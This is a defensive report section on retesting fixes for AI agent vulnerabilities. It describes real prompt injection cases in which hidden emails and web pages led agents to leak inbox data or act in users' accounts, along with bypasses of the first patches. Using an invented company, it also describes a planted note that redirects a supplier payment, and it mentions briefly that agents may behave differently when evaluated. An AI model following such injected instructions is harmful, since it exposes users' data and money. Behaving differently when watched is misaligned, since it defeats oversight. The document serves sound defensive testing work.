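In June 2025, the security company Radware reported that one malicious email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak personal data from a user's inbox. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the agent added the data to a web address and opened that address, which sent the data to the attacker's server. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September.

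On 26 September, Radware reported a way round the new protection. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, but an attacker could still extract data through addresses ChatGPT opened unaltered. Replaying the original email would presumably have failed, so a tester who tried nothing else would have reported that the fix worked. OpenAI fixed the new flaw on 16 December.

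The protection blocked one method of sending data out, but the harmful outcome was still possible. This is another reason to define success by the outcome, such as "private data reaches our test server", rather than by the method.

Another of OpenAI's protections stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use the service. Testers who check a rule about using two tools together should therefore try both orders.

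Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicising such flaws. But according to Radware's timeline, Bugcrowd, the platform that received the report, reproduced the second attack before passing the report to OpenAI.

Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, shows that even a retest with a good result can be wrong. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe how instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet's assistant act inside a user's other accounts. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Their timeline for 2025 runs as follows:

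- 25 July: they report the flaw to Perplexity.
- 27 July: Perplexity makes a first fix.
- 28 July: their retest shows that the fix is incomplete.
- 13 August: their final test suggests that Perplexity has patched the flaw.
- 20 August: they publish, and later add that further testing found the problem only partly fixed.

They don't explain which attacks got through, so a simple replay might have caught the failure of 28 July. A replay is less likely to have caught the later failure, because the same people had tested the fix a week before publication and found nothing. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw, and Brave found new attack routes through screenshots two months after the August fix.

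A similar problem is easier to examine in ordinary code. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) studied PraisonAI, a software framework for building agents. A flaw let it run local code that nobody had approved, so its developers added a check. The original attack failed in version 4.6.31, but another part of the program could still load the same kind of code without the check. The developers fixed this second flaw in version 4.6.32, and it received its own entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

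These cases show that replay alone is too weak a test, even for companies with experienced security teams. They don't show how often fixes are incomplete, because researchers have more reason to publish a failure than a fix that held. Garware also found only one example of this kind, in a small sample chosen by hand.

### Checking an enforced limit

If the fix is a limit in ordinary code, testers can check it directly, as with the $201 refund in the permission review. For the new limit on refunds, they could use the agent's account in the sandbox to do the following:

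1. Request a $150 refund on a $320 order. The service should pay it.
2. Request another $150 on the same order. The service should refuse.
3. Request $50 on that order. The service should pay, because the total is exactly $200.
4. On a fresh order, send two $150 requests at the same moment. The service should pay only one.
5. Send a refund request straight to the payment company. It should fail, because the agent no longer holds the key.

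A refusal here is much stronger evidence than a malicious ticket that fails once, because ordinary code usually gives the same answer to the same request. Step 4 is an exception because its result depends on split-second timing, so the testers should repeat it many times.

Suppose step 4 fails at the invented company and the service pays both refunds. In January, the agent sent its two requests one after the other, so the fix would block a replay of the original attack and look complete.

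The payments in steps 1 and 3 matter as much as the refusals, because a crashed service also refuses everything. Garware therefore counts an attack as blocked only if an authorised action succeeds in the same run, and otherwise records the run as inconclusive. Garware also checked the test program on 14 scenarios, most of them deliberate faults, and got the expected verdict each time.

The exposed key needs a different direct check. The payment company should refuse the old key, and the new key should not appear in any log after a successful refund, a refused refund and an error. The check includes an error because programs often log more detail when something goes wrong.

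Direct checks don't replace malicious tickets entirely. The payment service might enforce its limit correctly while the agent still uses an older connection that engineers forgot to remove. Sending a few dozen malicious tickets through the whole workflow can reveal this mistake.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

A new model, a filter or a revised instruction only lowers an attack's success rate, so testers need repeated trials rather than one request to verify the fix.

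An instruction that tells the agent to ask for approval also belongs in this group, even though it sounds like a hard limit. One of the patches that Mecca and colleagues tested told the agent to show a risk warning and wait for the user's agreement. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the risky script without showing the warning. Across all five skills, the attacks worked in 13 of 30 runs before patching and in 3 of 30 afterwards.

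Suppose the invented company replaces its model and the malicious ticket then fails in all 60 attempts. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. As with repeated attempts earlier, the chance that all *n* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true rate. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

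*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 60 attempts, *p* is about 4.9%, which is a one-sided 95% bound. If the true rate were higher, all 60 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. The Wilson interval from the earlier attack results would reach about 6%, because it allows for error in both directions.

A simpler version can be calculated in one's head. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons who reported operations without any complications, and warned them that complications could still occur.

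| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound | 3/*n* | Chance of missing a flaw with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 5% |

Even the last row leaves some risk. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 50 independent tries has about a 39% chance of at least one success. The company has to decide whether that is tolerable before it chooses how many retest attempts to run. For a leak that nobody can undo, 300 attempts seem a reasonable minimum. At one minute each, they take only five hours of machine time.

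If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the attack still works. The testers should report 1 in 300, and shouldn't treat the success as bad luck and start again.

People are inconsistent too, so the employee who approves the agent's replies needs repeated tests. With the owner's permission, the company's staff could plant two fake leaks a day in the approval queue for 30 working days, using made-up customers and a test mailbox. Planting all 60 in one afternoon would be faster, but it would make the employee unusually alert.

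Suppose the employee stops 54 of the 60 leaks. The miss rate is then 10%, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 20%, which fits the earlier estimate that about 3% of malicious tickets would still cause a leak. Multiplying the upper end of that interval by 43%, the upper end for the malicious ticket, gives almost 9%. That figure is too pessimistic because both true rates would have to be unusually high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that combining several estimates compounds the pessimism of the 3/*n* rule.

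### Attacks outside the sample

The bound applies only to the attacks the testers ran and the conditions they ran them under. If they sent one ticket 300 times, they have learned very little about a differently written one. Before OpenAI's second fix, someone could have replayed Radware's first email thousands of times without learning that another kind of email still worked.

Using more variants gives broader coverage but less certainty about each one. If testers send 30 different tickets ten times each and all 300 attempts fail, the average success rate across those tickets is probably below 1%. But one of the tickets could still have a true success rate of 26%, and an attacker who found it would use it every time.

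The same caution applies to the results of Mecca and colleagues. They describe two of their patches as fully closing the flaw because the attack failed against all six models, but they seem to have run it only once per model. Even if the six models behaved identically, six failed attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 39%.

No formula can extend the bound to attacks that nobody has thought of, because attackers don't pick their methods at random from the testers' list. The adaptive layer addresses this gap, but its result is harder to express as a number, so the testers should again report how much effort they put into it.

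A sensible plan for retesting a behaviour fix might include 300 attempts with the original ticket, ten attempts with each of 30 variants, and two days of adaptive work. Testers would then use new attempts to measure any promising ticket they found during the adaptive work.

### Recording what was tested

A retest result is hard to interpret without knowing which agent produced it. For each retest, the record should include:

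- the model's exact version and settings
- the agent's instructions, and any filters around the model
- the code and descriptions of its tools
- an export of its permissions
- the contents of its memory before each attempt
- the attack texts, the program that scores the results, and any model that acts as judge

Testers should read these details from the running system, because release notes can be wrong. Garware's test programs print the version they have loaded. The published history of the PraisonAI flaw says the first fix came in version 4.5.139, but Garware found that the released files didn't contain the check until 4.5.140. For CrewAI, another framework, some vulnerability databases implied that any release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe, but Garware's attack still worked on 1.11.0.

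The scoring program can also make mistakes. Garware found that a file left over from an earlier run could make a blocked attack look successful, and solved this by giving each run a new random code. At the invented company, each attempt should use a new made-up order number, because otherwise an old email in the test mailbox could count as a new leak.

AWS recommends keeping test scenarios and results in storage that preserves earlier versions. The company should also keep a working copy of the old agent, though it may not be able to keep the model because providers retire old ones. After that, nobody can repeat the original test exactly.

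### The retest rule for card payments

The payment card industry already makes retesting compulsory. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets security rules for organisations that handle card data. Under Requirement 11.4.4 of version 4.0.1, they must correct exploitable weaknesses found in a penetration test, according to the risk each one poses, and then repeat the testing to verify the corrections. They must also keep the results of tests and corrections for at least 12 months.

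PCI DSS v4.0.1 was still current in mid-2026, when the PCI Security Standards Council began work on the next version. Its *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1* invited suggestions from 3 June to 20 July, including ideas about supporting AI.

Requirement 11.4.4 is a good precedent for making the retest a normal part of the job, but an agent needs a more thorough retest. GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing* interprets the retest as a check on the original vulnerabilities, not a repeat of the whole test. On this reading, the organisation should fix any new weakness that turns up but isn't required to. It could apparently comply by doing little more than replaying the original attacks.

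This may be adequate for conventional software when engineers have removed the faulty code. It would have been inadequate for ShadowLeak, where the important question was whether the data could leave by another route. If the invented company's payments fall under PCI DSS, it should treat the rule as a minimum and write the other three layers into its contract with the testing firm.

### Original testers or fresh ones

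The people who found a weakness can usually retest it faster because they know which variants nearly worked and don't need another briefing. Zvika Babo, a Radware researcher, worked on both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, and his knowledge of the first attack probably helped him find the second.

The original testers may keep trying the same sort of attack. If they recommended the fix, it is also awkward for them to report that it failed. A new tester avoids both problems but may spend the first day learning how refunds work.

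Under PCI DSS, the original testers typically do the retest but don't have to, according to Schellman, a firm that assesses compliance with the standard. Whoever does it needs suitable training or experience and must be organisationally independent of the systems under test. At the invented company, the engineers who built the payment service can run the direct checks as a rehearsal, but somebody else should run the checks used to judge the fix.

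These examples are weak evidence for either choice, since nobody gave the same fix to both groups and compared the results. For a serious finding, it is probably best to split the work. The original testers can replay the attack and try variants, then a new person can spend a day or two attacking the fix. That person should read a description of the fix before the original ticket, so that their first ideas are independent.

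PCI DSS also says that a penetration test that finds nothing typically reflects badly on the tester. That is reasonable for a first test of a large network, but too harsh for a retest of one repaired weakness, where everyone hopes to find nothing. The owner can guard against a lazy retest by asking for the logs of failed attempts.

### Closed, reduced, open and accepted

Each finding should leave the retest with a clear outcome:

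- **Closed:** an enforced limit or a removed permission now prevents the harm by every route the testers know of, and ordinary work still functions.
- **Reduced:** the harm happens less often or does less damage, but it can still happen.
- **Open:** the attack still works about as well as before, nobody has retested the fix, or the retest was inconclusive.
- **Accepted:** a named person with enough authority has agreed in writing to live with the remaining risk until a set date.

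Acceptance is a management decision, so it can apply to a finding that is reduced or open. It shouldn't replace the test result. A director who sees only "accepted" can't tell whether the attack works once in a thousand attempts or half the time.

Under these definitions, a new model that resists 300 malicious tickets has reduced the leak, not closed it. This is stricter than common usage, and some companies will dislike findings they can never close. But Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's retest of 13 August also had a good result, and readers learn much more from "reduced, with no successes in 300 attempts" than from "fixed".

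The invented company's record on 5 March 2027 might look like this.

| Finding | Result of the retest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed key | The payment company refuses the old key, and no log contains the new one | Closed |
| Leaked order | An employee stops 54 of 60 planted leaks | Reduced, and accepted until 30 April |
| Excess refund | The service refuses a second request but pays both if they arrive together | Open |
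| Revealed instructions | The agent still reveals them, but they no longer help an attacker | Accepted |

The excess refund shouldn't be marked as reduced just because the original attack no longer works, since an attacker can get the same money with hardly any more effort by sending two tickets at once. The leaked order can't be marked as closed until engineers have limited the lookups and testers have checked the new limit, including the route through the agent's notes.

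### When the results go out of date

A retest shows how the agent behaves on the day of the test. AWS warns that untested controls weaken unnoticed as attackers' techniques evolve and configurations drift. It recommends automated scans at every deployment and on a schedule, along with regular exercises led by people.

PCI DSS requires penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. It lists the kinds of change an organisation must consider, and most have an equivalent for an agent.

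| Change listed in PCI DSS | At the invented company | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or upgraded software | A new model, revised instructions or another tool | Malicious and ordinary tickets, and direct checks on a new tool |
| A new flow of data | The agent starts to read customers' photographs | Attacks through the photographs |
| A changed boundary | Another agent gets access to the same memory | The permission review, and attacks that pass through memory |
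| Changed supporting systems | A new customer login or logging system | Direct checks that rely on logins or logs |
| A changed supplier | A different payment company | Every check on refunds and keys |

Other events can undermine a retest result even if nobody has changed the agent. If the number of tickets doubles, the employee who approves replies has half as long for each one, so the result of 54 out of 60 no longer applies. A newly published attack can make the list of variants out of date. A bug discovered in the scoring program can invalidate results that looked sound when the testers reported them.

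Limits enforced in code last longer than changes in the agent's behaviour. If the company switches models, the payment service will still reject a second $150 refund, because its check doesn't depend on the model. But malicious tickets could fool the agent at a completely different rate, so the testers have to measure that rate again. A company that expects to change models several times a year can avoid a lot of retesting by fixing its worst findings in code.

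The provider can also change the model without the company's involvement, by pointing the same product name at a newer version. The company should request a version that will not change, where the provider offers one, and check every day that the version in its logs matches the one in the retest report. If the versions differ, the company should keep the old result on record with its date, but nobody should rely on it until the testers have run the tickets again.

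## When should the engagement expand?

The invented company now has a retest record, dated 5 March 2027. Its finance department has asked for the testers to start on the supplier invoice agent, because that agent pays out far more money than the order support agent does. The company must first decide whether to expand the engagement.

### Who decides

Someone with authority over everything in the proposed scope should decide whether to expand the engagement. The head of customer support can't authorize an attack on finance's workflow, so at the invented company the chief operating officer decides. The testers should explain what they found and what they would test next, but they shouldn't make the final decision, because a firm that charges by the day benefits from a larger scope.

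The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs the AIUC-1 certification scheme for AI agents, divides the roles in the same way. Its *Response to Consultation* (2026), written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. An independent assessor tests the agent, and the financial institution decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

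The chief operating officer has three options:

- **Widen:** add one named thing to the scope, such as a workflow or a tool.
- **Hold:** keep the present scope while engineers finish their fixes, and set a date to decide again.
- **Reduce:** take access away from the testers, the agent or both, for example after a test reaches a real customer's record.

The company can also stop after one workflow if the others carry too little risk to justify the cost.

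### Criteria for widening the scope

No published standard appears to set criteria for widening a security test of an agent. The five criteria in this table are this report's own, based on the guidance, test results and incidents described so far. The last column shows where the invented company stood on each one on 5 March.

| Criterion | Evidence to ask for | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| No path to serious harm is open | Findings ranked again for the wider scope | Fails: the payment service pays two refunds that arrive together |
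| Testers have retested the fixes | A retest report that names the version tested | Passes for the fixes made so far |
| The logs can reconstruct what the agent did | Someone new to the tests explains ten attempts from the logs alone | Passes: 10 of 10 |
| Staff can stop the agent | A timed drill | Fails: three refunds went out after the stop |
| A named person has accepted the remaining risk | A signed record with an expiry date | Passes: the chief operating officer has signed |

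The company has to rank its findings again when the scope expands, because the same flaw can then do more harm. In the order-support workflow, the excess refund ranked third of four findings, since an attacker could gain only the price of their own orders. But supplier invoices have gone through the same payment service since February, and the largest is for $40,000. If the service can pay a refund twice, it may also pay that invoice twice.

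The leaked order is harder to judge, because an employee's check has reduced the leak but not stopped it. Widening the scope before engineers limit order lookups on 30 April seems reasonable here, since the invoice agent can't read customers' orders and the testers use made-up ones. Waiting would also leave a live payment agent untested for several more weeks, though a cautious owner might still prefer to wait.

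For the log check, the reviewer should be able to trace each payment back to a ticket through the tool calls, permissions and approvals in between. As in the attack tests, the agent's own explanation doesn't count as evidence, and AIUC also recommends relying on records of the agent's actions. Tracing is harder with several agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical payment that passes through a chain of agents, where fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused an error.

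In the stop drill, the testers start 20 refunds in the sandbox, ask the duty manager to stop the agent, and count the payments that follow. The invented company's agent stopped within two minutes, but the payment service still paid three refunds that were waiting in its queue. Three refunds at $200 each would cost at most $600, but three invoices at $40,000 each would cost $120,000, so the stop also has to freeze the queue.

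Strict criteria leave the next workflow untested during a hold, which is a problem if that workflow is already live. If a fix will take months, the testers could attack the invoice agent in a sandbox with a separate, corrected copy of the payment service, and leave the shared service for later. The company would still need to protect the live agent in the meantime.

### Six ways the scope can grow

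| Change | At the invented company | What the testers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| More data | Order support reads customers' photographs | Can a photograph carry instructions? |
| A new tool | It can book a courier | Can a stranger send a parcel at the company's expense? |
| Write access | It can change delivery addresses as well as read them | Can one customer change another's address? |
| More users | Wholesale customers can send tickets | Do larger orders make an attack more profitable? |
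| Less human approval | Replies go out without an employee's check | How many leaks did the employee stop? |
| Another workflow | The testers start on supplier invoices | What do the two workflows share? |

The first five changes alter the agent itself, so each also needs a separate decision about deployment.

Microsoft's *Managing and governing Agents* uses a similar scale for its own agents. An agent that only retrieves information inside Microsoft 365 is at the lower-risk end. Risk rises as agents use business data, act autonomously and communicate through outside channels.

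Write access is easy to add by accident if one role covers both reading and writing. Microsoft recommends using separate roles or tools for the two, and limiting the resources an agent can reach, the data it can use and the operations it can perform. An expansion request can specify the same limits. "Change the delivery address on the ticket author's unshipped orders" gives testers a much clearer target than "add the address tool".

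Reduced human approval is also easy to miss, because it doesn't change the permission table. Once engineers have limited order lookups, the head of customer support will probably want to stop checking about 68 emails a day. That may be sensible, but any leak the employee would have caught will then reach a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

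Schellman, which audits companies for AIUC-1, says a company with several agents typically starts with the highest-risk ones. This fits the earlier advice to assess the most dangerous live workflows first and supports finance's request.

### One change at a time

Suppose the invented company changes its model, adds the address tool and drops the employee's check on the same day. A malicious ticket that had failed in all 300 attempts now succeeds in 12 of 300. Nobody can tell which change is responsible, so the company might have to reverse all three.

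If the company makes the three changes one at a time and tests after each, it will usually know where a new weakness came from. Three changes can combine in seven ways, but three rounds of testing are enough because the company will only ever run three of those combinations: the first change alone, the first two together, and all three.

Some changes work only in combination. For example, the limit on order lookups may depend on a new customer login, and the login on the limit. The testers should attack such changes together. If an attack succeeds, they can switch off or replace one part at a time in the sandbox to find the cause.

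Even a single change requires testing the older tools it affects, such as an email tool that uses addresses the agent can now edit.

Changes that only remove access are an exception. The company can remove several unneeded permissions at once, then run its ordinary tickets to check that the agent still works.

### What carries over from the first stage

| From order support | Use for supplier invoices |
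|---|---|
| Contract terms and emergency contacts | Yes, once someone has checked that they are current |
| Sandbox and scoring program | Yes, with made-up suppliers and new criteria for success |
| Malicious tickets | As a starting point for malicious invoices |
| Direct checks on the payment service | For refunds only, because invoices need different limits |
| Attack success rates | No, because the invoice agent has other instructions and tools |
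| The employee's 54 catches in 60 | No, because spotting a leaked order is a different task from spotting a false invoice |
| Authorisation and risk acceptance | No, because they cover order support alone |

AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the company can show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the system. Repeating a test is sometimes easier than proving this. The direct checks on refunds take minutes, so the testers should rerun them whenever engineers change the payment service for invoices.

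### Adding supplier invoices

On 5 March, the invented company's chief operating officer decides not to expand the scope yet, because the payment service can make the same payment twice and the stop drill failed. The invoice agent is live and uses the same service, so finance staff start releasing its payments by hand, one at a time.

Engineers change the service to handle one request at a time for each order or invoice, and to freeze its queue when someone stops an agent. On 17 March, the testers send 300 pairs of simultaneous requests, and the service pays only one request in each pair. The second stop drill also succeeds. On 19 March, the chief operating officer widens the scope to include supplier invoices.

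The second stage then goes through four steps.

1. **New authorisation.** The chief operating officer signs a scope statement for 22 March to 9 April. It covers sandbox copies of the invoice inbox, purchase orders, supplier records and payment service. All suppliers are made up, and the testers may not contact real ones.
2. **Revised workflow map.** The testers discover that the two agents share a store of notes. Before it pays a supplier, the invoice agent looks there for complaints about faulty goods.
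3. **Tests of the added part.** The testers send invoices with hidden instructions, new bank details, duplicate numbers and amounts above the purchase order. They also send ordinary invoices that the agent should pay.
4. **Tests across the connection.** The testers try to use each workflow to cause harm in the other.

The testers need their order-support access back only for the last step, so the company can keep the added exposure small by restoring it for just the final three days.

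| Test across the connection | Safe result |
|---|---|
| A malicious ticket plants a note that a supplier has changed banks, and then an ordinary invoice arrives from that supplier | The invoice agent pays the account on file |
| A malicious invoice plants a note telling order support to refund every lamp | Order support refunds only what policy allows |
| Order support's account asks the payment service to pay an invoice | The service refuses |
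| Refunds reach their $2,000 daily limit | Invoices still go out, under their own limit |
| Staff stop order support | Refunds stop and invoices continue |

Suppose the invoice agent fails the first test by paying the bank account named in the planted note in 4 of 60 attempts, or about 7% (95% interval roughly 3 to 16%). When the testers send the same invoice 60 times without the note, the agent pays the right account every time, so the note is almost certainly the cause.

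This result should stop further expansion. A stranger who has never seen the invoice inbox could redirect a $40,000 payment by writing to customer support. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed this route.

The chief operating officer cuts off the invoice agent's access to the notes the same day. Finance staff look up complaints themselves and keep releasing live payments by hand. Engineers then make the payment service reject any supplier account that finance hasn't approved. The testers retest both changes before anyone discusses adding the staff-questions or code-maintenance workflow.

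### The Five Eyes guidance on progressive deployment

The closest official advice on when to expand is the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners from the rest of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership published on 1 May 2026. It covers what a deployed agent may do, but not testers' access.

The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, so risk stays limited until operators and users understand its limitations. The organisation should keep evaluating the agent and use the results to decide when to expand its scope, or when to roll back its access and autonomy after a failure. The agencies also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself.

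For rollback, they recommend keeping earlier versions so an organisation can return to one that behaved well, and restricting permissions automatically when an agent does something unexpected. At the invented company, the payment service could lower its limit to $0 if the agent requests a payment to an unknown account. Restoring an old version doesn't recover money already sent, so the company should restrict permissions first and investigate afterwards.

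One of the agencies' hypothetical cases closely resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the workflow and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

The guidance gives no thresholds, so an organisation can't use it to decide whether 1 success in 300 attempts is acceptable. It does advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, the invented company shouldn't let an agent pay a $40,000 invoice without a person's approval, however well the agent does in tests.

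### Microsoft's gate and AIUC-1

Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* describes a more concrete gate. An organisation decides in advance which attacks each new agent must face and how severe a weakness must be to count as a failure. The development team submits the results of an automated scan to security reviewers. If the scan finds anything above the threshold, the agent can't go into production until the team fixes the problem and reruns the scan.

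The depth of testing depends on the risk. Microsoft contrasts an internal agent that answers common questions with a customer-facing one that can start financial transactions. At the invented company, staff questions might need only the basic scan, while order support and supplier invoices would need the most thorough one.

This gate has a clear rule for failure, which the Five Eyes guidance lacks, but it has two weaknesses for the invented company. It applies to new agents, so an existing agent that gains a tool might not have to pass it. And if the second scan uses the same attacks as the first, it shows little beyond whether those attacks still work. Other Microsoft pages partly address the first weakness. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* also recommends tests when developers upgrade a model, and scheduled tests after deployment. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation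 Cadence* warns that an organisation that tests only at deployment is relying on stale results.

The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 calls for adversarial testing at least quarterly. It also calls for outside experts to test, at least quarterly, whether an agent's tool calls can carry out unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. HITRUST, which publishes a security framework, asks for assessments before an organisation deploys new models or significantly changed infrastructure, and at least annually after that.

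A timetable alone isn't enough, because a company could add a tool the day after a quarterly test and wait three months to test it. AIUC-1 reduces this gap by requiring internal tests before deployment for any change that needs formal approval. Its examples include a new model, altered system instructions and added or removed safeguards, but not a new tool. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board has a longer list that includes tools, permissions, memory and approval thresholds, and the invented company would do better to use that one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* also call for independent assessments after significant changes or when new risks emerge.

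A full record of an agent's chain of actions is also optional under AIUC-1, so a certificate does not guarantee that a company meets the third criterion above, on reconstructing what the agent did.

### False assurance

A gate can leave people more confident than they should be, because managers may hear that an agent "passed" and stop worrying about it.

Certificates have this problem too. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which tools and data flows the audit covers. AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would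 lose money if certified agents failed. This gives AIUC a reason to test well, but the incentive is weaker while few customers make claims.

Zeltser still considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. He advises buyers to check what the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest, says certification doesn't guarantee safety and warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods could make many institutions overconfident in the same way.

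The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more pessimistic about the tests themselves. They say that small changes in wording can alter test results, that the results only partly reflect real conditions, and that these problems can make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated.

These are good reasons to treat a pass as weak evidence, but not to abandon gates. A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, because one unauthorised payment proves that a route to making one exists. The invented company's gate caught the double payment before the testers moved on, which would have been useful even if the gate had missed other flaws.

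The company can make each decision less likely to be misunderstood by recording it as "widened to supplier invoices until 9 April, on this version, after these tests" instead of "passed". It should set the failure thresholds in advance, as with the criteria for a successful attack. It should also keep the payment limits in place after a pass, so that a missed flaw costs a known amount.

Before the second stage, an engineer could also test the gate by planting ten known flaws in the sandbox without telling the testers. If the testers find only seven, the chief operating officer has a rough idea of how much the real tests might be missing. The real tests could well be missing more than that, because engineers can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about.
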